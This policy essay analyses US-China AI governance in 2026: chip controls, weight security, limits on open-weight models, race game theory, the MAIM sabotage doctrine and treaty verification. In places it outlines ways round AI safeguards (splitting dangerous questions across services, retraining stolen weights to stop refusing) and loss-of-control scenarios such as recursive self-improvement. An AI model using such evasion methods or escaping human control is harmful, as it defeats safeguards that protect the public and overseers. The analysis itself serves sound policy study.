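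Firmware, the software closest to a chip's hardware, could help prevent chip smuggling. A chip can estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it from several known places. The firmware could shut the chip down if someone took it to the wrong country or if it failed to renew a digital licence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this would reduce smuggling but not end it.

These proposals are based on the export controls on uranium and nerve gas ingredients, which supplier countries coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group. Similar controls on chips would work fairly well against a group that tried to train its own advanced AI model. But terrorists are much more likely to use a model that someone else has already trained. Running one takes few chips, and they could rent those.

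The location checks would not help much either. They are accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell which country a chip is in but not whether it is in a university or a cult's compound. Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy, legal organisation until the subway attack, and it could have bought chips openly in Japan. Tracking chips is therefore mostly a way to control what states have. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a company in Singapore that smuggles its chips to China.

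### Guarding weights and public services

Hendrycks and colleagues propose protecting the weights much as governments protect weapons secrets, by vetting people and limiting what each of them can see. AI companies would give fewer employees access to the weights. Governments would let companies check job applicants more thoroughly, and would warn companies about hackers' methods and about dismissed employees who seemed dangerous. A company could also announce, truthfully or not, that it had hidden flaws in its weights, to make thieves afraid to use stolen copies.

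A weapons laboratory can cut itself off from the outside world, but an AI company has to run its models on computers that serve millions of customers. It would also lose staff if it vetted them strictly. Hendrycks and colleagues write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. This is one reason they aim only to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, not the most capable states.

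That lower aim leaves a gap, because if Chinese spies copied an American model, terrorists could steal it from either country. Washington would then want Chinese laboratories to be secure, much as it wanted Russian uranium stores to be secure after 1991. But helping a rival guard its model weights also makes the rival harder to spy on, which neither government is likely to want.

The safeguards on public AI services resemble the checks DNA synthesis companies make before they fill an order. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. "Circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is dealing with weapons. A virologist who proved her identity could get fuller answers than an anonymous user. Governments would test the safeguards, and a company would be partly liable if someone used its model to cause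 great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past the safeguards.

A DNA company can compare each order with a list of known pathogens. An AI company has a harder job, because a patient attacker can split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts and send them to several companies. Even so, these safeguards are probably the most cost-effective of the proposals, and a company can adopt them without waiting for any foreign government. The AI safeguards stop working once an attacker has the model's weights, since he can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

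### Banning the release of expert virologists

This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree never to allow the release of weights for models as skilled as an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as the precedent.

A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous AI models would be easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect. A government can hide anthrax for decades, but other governments can download a published model and test it, so they could catch a violation without inspectors. Nobody could undo a violation, though, so to be of much use the ban would have to make developers test their models before release, and governments would have to accept one another's tests.

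They would also have to decide what counts as an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. A ban based on written tests might cover many models, including some that would not help a beginner much in a laboratory, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. Laboratory trials would be a better test, but they take months, and developers would have newer models to release by then.

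Scientists could still use expert-level models through a company's own service, so the ban would harm medicine less than a ban on the models themselves. Scientists in countries that distrust American companies, or that the companies refuse to serve, would lose more.

### Why open-weight models change the game

In the denial game, each state guards its own materials whatever its rival does, as long as the reduction in risk is worth the expense. Refusals and filters probably meet this condition, since they are cheap and companies already use them. Better security for model weights is more expensive, but it also protects a company's most valuable property.

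A second badly guarded store of uranium gives thieves another chance, but a second open-weight model of equal ability adds little to the danger, because the first is already available to everyone. Suppose that publishing one model creates a 10 per cent chance of an attack in which each state loses 100, that publishing a second leaves this chance unchanged, and that a state loses 4 by keeping its developers from publishing. The numbers are invented, as before, and lower is better.

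| | B restricts | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 4, 4 | 14, 10 |
| **A publishes** | 10, 14 | 10, 10 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the earlier table, where it was 19, 19, but this changes A's reasoning. If B restricts, A does better by restricting too, because it loses 4 instead of 10. If B publishes, A loses 14 by restricting and 10 by publishing, because restricting would add a burden and leave A facing the same danger. If A thinks B will restrict with probability *p*, A loses 4 + 10(1 − *p*) on average by restricting, which is less than 10 only when *p* is above 0.4.

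A and B therefore have to trust each other, which they did not need to do when guarding uranium. A state that would lose more than 10 by restricting should publish regardless of what it expects its rival to do.

### What each country would give up

China would probably lose more from a broad restriction on open models. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that almost all of China's models are open. Chinese developers chose openness to spread their models widely at home and abroad. It also suits a country short of advanced chips, because foreign users can run the models on their own computers. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure on open models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

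The United States would give up less, because its leading companies sell access to closed models. A ban might even help those companies by removing cheap competitors, so Beijing has reason to be suspicious of anyone in Washington who proposes one. But American universities and small companies use open models too. The United States does not restrict them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them for their "geostrategic value". If American developers stopped publishing while Chinese ones continued, the United States would lose influence abroad and gain almost no safety.

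A narrow ban would require giving up less, particularly if developers could remove the dangerous skill and publish the rest of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

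Leaving out this material does not seem to have set Moonshot back much. It published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The company also acted without a treaty, which is mildly encouraging. But the safety gain was small too. A model that writes and understands software very well can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it, and an attacker can train the model further on that material.

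Filtering might work better for biology, where practical knowledge of how to grow a particular virus is harder to deduce from general skill. AISI's results with protein models somewhat support this, though the same warning about further training applies. If filtering did work, China could keep most of its open models and still accept a ban on releasing models with expert virology skills.

### Asking China to guard chips it cannot buy

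Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States urge China to safeguard its AI chips, since both countries would suffer from a catastrophe. In the same chapter, they also recommend stricter export controls, partly to stop chips from reaching China, and it is hard to do both.

The American government is now much more active on export controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Chinese developers had been getting round import limits by using data centres in other countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting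 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said afterwards that the best chip China could buy with a licence was still the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips.

The comparison with uranium does not work well here. When the United States paid to protect Russian uranium in the 1990s, it accepted that Russia would have some, so Russia could admit what it held without losing it. A Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would be confessing that it had bought them, and an honest Chinese register would give the Commerce Department a list of violations to investigate. Firmware that can shut down a stolen chip could also let Washington shut down a Chinese data centre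 in a crisis, and China's own chips would not carry American firmware.

All of this makes a joint system unlikely, though China could still keep track of its chips for its own reasons without showing the records to anyone. Developing countries that resented the Australia Group's controls were more willing to accept limits under a treaty that also bound the suppliers, but the United States has not offered to limit its own chips.

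Arguably, denying China chips does more to keep AI from terrorists than guarding the chips would. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the best open models fell further behind the closed ones, governments and companies would have more time to repair software and prepare for misuse before everyone had the same abilities.

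This benefit may be real, and it does not depend on Chinese consent. But it comes from slowing China's whole AI industry, which Beijing suspects is the purpose of American talk of safety. Washington may find it harder to get an agreement on open models if it relies on this method first.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute. Later that year, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A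 Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI. Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", which is a fair description of a denial agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May without mentioning non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. So the stated purpose of stopping terrorists came from one American official.

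Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. The next public step was his meeting on 20 September with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a discussion of AI but gave no specifics (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

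Xi came to Washington that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments afterwards confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives its official purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House said Xi had agreed to use Trump's term, but two months later Xinhua's English reports still used "artificial intelligence".

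Neither government has publicly explained in any detail what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might or might not cover a case in which an American company discovered a terrorist using its model to design a virus.

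In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described his hopes for the dialogue at the Shenzhen meeting. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that China and the United States should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The clearest AI result the Americans announced concerned military decisions, not terrorists. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump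 and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither terrorism nor biology appears in the White House's wording on the dialogue and the incident channel, the Chinese foreign ministry's May statement, or Xinhua's report from Shenzhen. The United States and China both support Resolution 1540, which covers terrorists and biological weapons but predates concern about AI models. On AI, they have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not yet published any promise to deny anyone access to a model.

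The gap between Bessent's words in May and the later texts may not mean much. Diplomats often begin with vague language, and the Chinese government may prefer to discuss terrorists in private. The two governments already work together against drug traffickers and online fraud, and Xi praised that cooperation at Shenzhen. But if they could agree on stopping terrorists as easily as the argument from precedent implies, it is a little surprising that they have not put that goal in writing.

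### What Chinese scholars want

The silence does not seem to come from Chinese doubt that the danger exists. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wrote before the May summit that AI could give non-state actors the power to carry out cyber and biological attacks. CISS has also published a warning that AI may give small groups biological abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and that neither China nor the United States would benefit. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao lists misuse by terrorists among the risks that the two countries should assess together.

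These are scholars, not officials, although the Chinese government allows them to publish and probably listens to some of them. The newsletter aisafetychina collects several of their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which shows where they would resist an American plan. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours cooperation on high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, but only on equal terms. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules and reviews that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models.

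Xiao herself considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises, and agreed ways to communicate about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published that September, she argues that the two countries should cooperate in such practical ways while they compete.

### The case for narrow talks

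Singer and the two Brookings authors recommend much the same thing from the American side. Singer wants the governments to focus on how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. He thinks the talks have better prospects than in 2024 because China now takes these risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

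Singer would also limit what the experts tell each other. They should not reveal the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data, or any specialised biological knowledge that could add to the danger. These limits matter because a detailed discussion of how a model could help a terrorist make a virus would also teach people how to make one. Singer rejects any deal in which the United States relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese promises about safety.

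MacCarthy and Schonander are even more cautious. In the dialogue they want, each country would describe how it tests its models and reduces the risks, and would then act on its own judgement rather than negotiate for concessions. They would keep chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on open models off the agenda, although experts from the two countries could work together on making open models safer. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former American official, who hopes for agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American abilities.

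The denial game supports this approach for cheap precautions. Neither country needs a promise from the other before taking them, so the two only need to share what they have learned. Such talks could improve safeguards in both countries for little money, and they would survive a period of poor relations better than a treaty with many conditions.

The approach is much weaker for open-weight models, because a country that restricts them on its own bears the burden and gains little. A mutual promise would add the most here, but MacCarthy and Schonander would leave the subject out because raising it now might end the talks. They allow that the two countries might discuss limits on release after building some trust, but developers will keep publishing stronger models in the meantime.

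One way to change China's mind would be to compensate it, as the United States once paid for security at Russian sites. Chips are the obvious thing to offer, but Singer rejects the idea and the new American rule makes it less likely. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject trading better chips for Chinese limits on open models. Their objection is understandable, because chips would strengthen China in every use of AI, including military ones, whereas the fences and locks Americans bought for Russia did not strengthen the Russian army. Access to American models for defending Chinese computer networks might be a smaller offer. But Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, its most capable hacking model at the time, and MacCarthy and Schonander consider the subject too sensitive to raise.

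### Lewis's conditions

Lewis doubts that the governments are ready for any agreement on AI and biological weapons. He thinks they would first need to see the same danger. American and Soviet leaders had lived through the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis, and their fear of another war made them willing to negotiate. AI has not yet caused a comparable shock.

Governments must also agree that the danger requires action. Lewis wrote in August 2026 that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China seemed to believe it could manage them without pausing development. He also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

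Lewis's claim that China is unwilling to talk has weakened since August, because Beijing has accepted the incident channel and Xi has asked for closer coordination. But Lewis's condition requires more than talks, and neither government has yet agreed to a significant sacrifice. His suspicion about motives also applies to both governments, since an American proposal to ban open models would mostly restrict Chinese ones.

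His remaining condition is that few countries take part, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He would keep the negotiations outside the United Nations and would not let companies join as equals of governments. Singer wants the American government to work closely with AI companies, which understand their own models best. The two views are compatible if companies advise their governments and leave the negotiating to diplomats, as chemical manufacturers did in the 1980s.

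An agreement between only the United States and China suits limits on their own arsenals. But if the two countries stopped the release of dangerous model weights, a company in a third country could still publish some. The two governments could agree first and then ask the Security Council to bind all other countries, as it did with Resolution 1540. The American government would probably object at present. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

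## Restraint between the AI powers themselves

The United States and China could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and still build whatever they liked for themselves. It is harder to argue from precedent that they would also limit their own most powerful AI.

The main objection to this precedent is that governments banned biological and chemical weapons once they could do without them. Nixon's staff thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and George H. W. Bush promised to destroy all American chemical weapons after winning a war without them. Hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing thinks they can do without advanced AI. Unlike nerve gas, it offers wealth in peacetime, and it might also give one country a decisive military lead.

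Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two sizes of lead in AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe from those as well, perhaps because its AI could locate every mobile launcher or shoot down every missile. They add that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up the invention of every later weapon. A president who gave up superintelligence would therefore lack even the rough idea of what he was giving up that Nixon had when he renounced biological weapons in 1969.

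Rivals have sometimes limited weapons they wanted, but the better examples are outside the two conventions. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against each other's missiles. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty similar to a limit on AI because it covered future technology as well as existing weapons, and each side gave up a possible advantage. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush explained that the country needed to defend itself against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. In the argument from precedent, fear of third parties is a reason for rivals to agree, but here it gave the United States a reason to leave.

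### Why the winner might lose too

The best reply to the objection is that the winner of a race might not be able to control what it had built. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and people would have little time to check each generation before it designed the next. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed with the best existing safeguards would probably lose control of it.

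They also describe a slower route, in which companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors have done so, until they can no longer manage without it.

Loss of control over an AI system differs from the accidents that germ programmes risked because it might endanger the rival as much as the country that built the system. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed people in that city but never endangered the United States. With AI, each government would therefore have a direct interest in the other's caution, much as both have an interest in well-guarded uranium.

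How likely this is remains a matter of opinion. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even that chance would justify a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of this danger, and do not think AI developers are on course to avoid it. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower.

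A second reply is that a government unsure of winning may prefer that nobody wins, even if it doesn't believe in runaway machines. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. That lead might be enough if AI research suddenly accelerated, but one theft or one clever idea could erase it. Without a limit, the United States would be betting its security on a short lead, and China would be betting on catching up in time. A limit on both countries would protect each of them against defeat.

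### What the odds would have to be

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when these replies succeed. Suppose that winning the race gives the winner 10 and the loser −10, that a loss of control gives each country −100, and that both get 0 if both hold back. Each country that races runs a separate risk of losing control. If both race and neither loses control, each has an even chance of winning.

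| A's expected result | Risk of 5 per cent per project | Risk of 20 per cent per project |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 4.5 | −12 |
| Only B races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −9.75 | −36 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. At 20 per cent, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty, just as Nixon didn't need one to give up biological weapons.

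A stops gaining from racing when the risk of disaster reaches about 10 per cent. If B holds back, A gains by racing only when the risk is below *G*/(*G* + *D*), where *G* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from the disaster. Here that is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If B races, A gains by joining in only when the risk is below the harm from losing divided by *D*, which is 10 per cent.

So the disagreement depends on how likely loss of control is and how much worse it would be than losing to a rival. A government that thought loss of control 100 times as bad as defeat would hold back at a risk of just over 1 per cent. One that thought it only twice as bad would race alone at any risk below a third. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the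 physicist Arthur Compton, who thought the Manhattan Project should test an atomic bomb only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was no more than three in a million.

The calculation favours restraint in two ways. It leaves out the wealth and medical progress that both countries would delay by holding back. It also assumes that a second project adds a separate risk, but the second might add hardly any if the two countries used similar methods. At a 20 per cent risk, A would then get −20 by joining B's race and −28 by staying out, so it would join, and restraint would again depend on each side trusting the other.

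The governments may also disagree about the size of the risk. If A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 5 per cent, B will race and A will hold back, with an expected payoff of −28 for A. A would then be willing to give up a great deal to stop B.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that willingness. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

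They describe the means as an escalation ladder that starts with spying on an AI company's messages and staff. Next come hidden attacks, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. The victim might not notice these, because training runs often go wrong anyway. Above these are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

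Data centres would be difficult to defend. A company could build one underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the great powers are already vulnerable to such attacks from one another and mainly need to recognise it.

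They prefer threats because they expect states to break treaties such as a voluntary moratorium unless someone threatens force. In their view, each side's military would still want the abilities the moratorium forbade, and without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

They are equally critical of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, has proposed. China could see the site by satellite, and they do not expect it to wait for the result before acting.

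MAIM has a serious timing problem. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival has a dangerous system, so a government must judge from outside how close the rival is. Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and if developers cannot tell, foreign spies will struggle too. American intelligence failed to grasp the size of Biopreparat for more than fifteen years, until a defector described it. A recursion might give a rival only a few months to find out.

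A government that acted too late would achieve nothing, and one that acted too early might attack a data centre full of ordinary business software. Such an attack would resemble the United States' bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, except that the data centre's owner would have nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want the powers to explain in advance what would provoke each step on the ladder, to build large data centres far from cities, and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also suggest joint off-switches and an understanding, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, that nobody will fortify data centres. These ideas are sensible, but most are agreements between rivals, and inspection is what rivals find hardest to grant. MAIM may discourage the largest and most visible projects without any treaty, but to be stable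 it seems to need much of the cooperation it was meant to replace.

### Three designs for a treaty

Other writers have tried to design the treaty itself. In March 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommended a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Scher and colleagues drafted a stricter one, article by article, that November. In a July 2026 paper, Finke assumes a limit on AI and considers how it should end.

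| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Large training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Models above a size threshold that fail a safety audit | Computing power used to train one model |
| **How others check** | Monitored chips, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Audits, chip sales records, satellites, inspections | Leaves this to other writers |
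| **How a party leaves** | 12 months' notice, and it must give up its large chip clusters | No exit clause proposed | 4 months' notice in extraordinary circumstances; the limit itself ends after 5 years unless extended |

All three start from the amount of computation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models trained with less computation than some that anyone can already download. People could keep using existing models.

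Scholefield and colleagues propose that government safety institutes examine any model above a computing threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the project, but no size of model would be banned outright. The institutes would set the threshold. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The agreement would also cover military models and require both the United States and China to join.

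The conditional design requires much less of governments, so it is probably easier to sign. But it depends on tests that can recognise a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues concede that this testing is immature, and quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An American institute and a Chinese one could examine similar models and disagree in good faith, and each would be judging its own country's companies.

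A cap on computation is easier to state but becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243 over the five years of Finke's agreement, so a run of 10²⁴ operations at the end could produce a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. Progress would probably slow if researchers could not run large experiments, but Finke accepts that a cap alone would not stop it.

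Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, a step they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Officials from the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so this might be feasible. But it would be far more intrusive than anything in the Chemical or Biological Weapons Convention, and it might still miss new methods, which can start with a few people and ordinary computers.

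### Inspecting chips

Scher and colleagues would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored buildings. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size, running at half its rated speed, would need about four years to complete 10²⁴ operations, which is too long to be of much use to a violator. It could pass the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, so smaller violations would be much easier to hide.

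The draft proposes challenge inspections of suspicious sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As the article is worded, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the monitoring data and letting them rely on their own intelligence services.

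Wasil and colleagues reviewed the OPCW and the biological convention in 2024 to find lessons for such a system. They concluded that inspection powers were vital to the OPCW and that the lack of them in the biological convention let the Soviet programme go undetected. They count challenge inspections among these vital powers, but no government appears ever to have requested one under the chemical convention. That convention's successes came from routine inspections of declared plants and from monitoring the destruction of stockpiles. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections would copy the least tested part of the chemical convention's inspection system.

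Their other lessons are more convincing. The OPCW reserves some council seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in their regions, and they suggest that leading AI powers could have a similar privilege. They also note that the OPCW cannot punish violators and may have to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so either could block Council action over its own violations.

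The Biological Weapons Convention has a support staff of three. An AI inspectorate would need many more experts than that, and would have to compete for them with the companies it inspected. Wasil and colleagues suggest that good engineers may not join an organisation that only enforces rules, and that it might have to offer them research work as well.

They expect governments that think AI is more dangerous to allow more access. This fits the calculation above and helps explain how governments would weigh transparency against security. A government that saw a 20 per cent chance of disaster might let foreigners into its data centres, while one that saw a 1 per cent chance would worry more about its secrets.

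Since 2024 the proposals have become more detailed, but the technology for checking AI limits is still unproven. Chips could in principle report their own activity, so both sides would need fewer inspections. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that such methods were at an early stage, and that an owner could defeat them by not updating a chip's software if nobody knew where the chip was. They propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access. Scholefield and colleagues rank built-in checks as the least feasible of their four methods, behind inspections, satellite monitoring, and customs and financial records. Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, and that they would stay honest mainly out of fear for their reputations. No rival governments appear to have tried any of these systems on each other's AI.

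We know more about finding a large data centre than about proving what happens inside it. An inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary use of a finished model.

### Leaving

A country can leave the biological convention with three months' notice, but Finke reports that none has. Nobody expects anthrax bombs to become safe and useful, so countries have had little reason to plan for the end of the ban. Many supporters of a limit on AI, by contrast, hope to lift it once the technology is safer. Finke examined the exit terms of the biological convention and a range of other agreements on arms and the environment, and found none that listed conditions for ending the whole agreement.

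Finke proposes that a new organisation spend five years working out what would make further development safe. If the parties could not then agree on its conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A party could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have put up a leading data centre in about that time, so the members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed date, companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

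The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make leaving almost impossible. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be subject to "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Parties could also take these actions against other members as a last resort, and members would promise in advance not to retaliate if the action met the treaty's conditions. The proposal would write much of MAIM into a treaty. It would make a quick breakout hard, but it is difficult to imagine an American or Chinese president agreeing in advance not to retaliate for an airstrike on his own territory.

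The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no exit clause. According to Finke, a country normally cannot withdraw from such a treaty under international law unless the other parties consent or a right to withdraw is implied. Powerful countries would probably demand an exit clause before signing.

An agreement that is easy to leave attracts members, but each of them will worry that the others are about to go. One that is hard to leave is more reassuring, but only a government that already thought AI extremely dangerous would join. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their agreement yet, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence.

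### What the two leaders have said

Trump has rejected anything resembling these treaties. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that on the day of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He concluded that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" and anything else that would "control and stifle" the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

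His wording leaves room for a bilateral deal, since a treaty with China alone need not be "globalist". But a president who thinks AI is almost completely good presumably puts the chance of losing control of it well below 10 per cent, and on that view racing makes sense.

Xi sounds more open to limits. At the White House he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In July, at a conference in Shanghai, he had called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to the same article.

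Xi may well be sincere, but the country that is behind also gives up less by accepting limits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Xi has not publicly offered to cap the size of Chinese models or to let foreign inspectors count Chinese chips. Such an offer would be much better evidence of sincerity than a general call for human control.

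The nearest thing to restraint so far is an understanding between the United States and China on military decisions. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne reports that he thought competition between the two countries would not affect this. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

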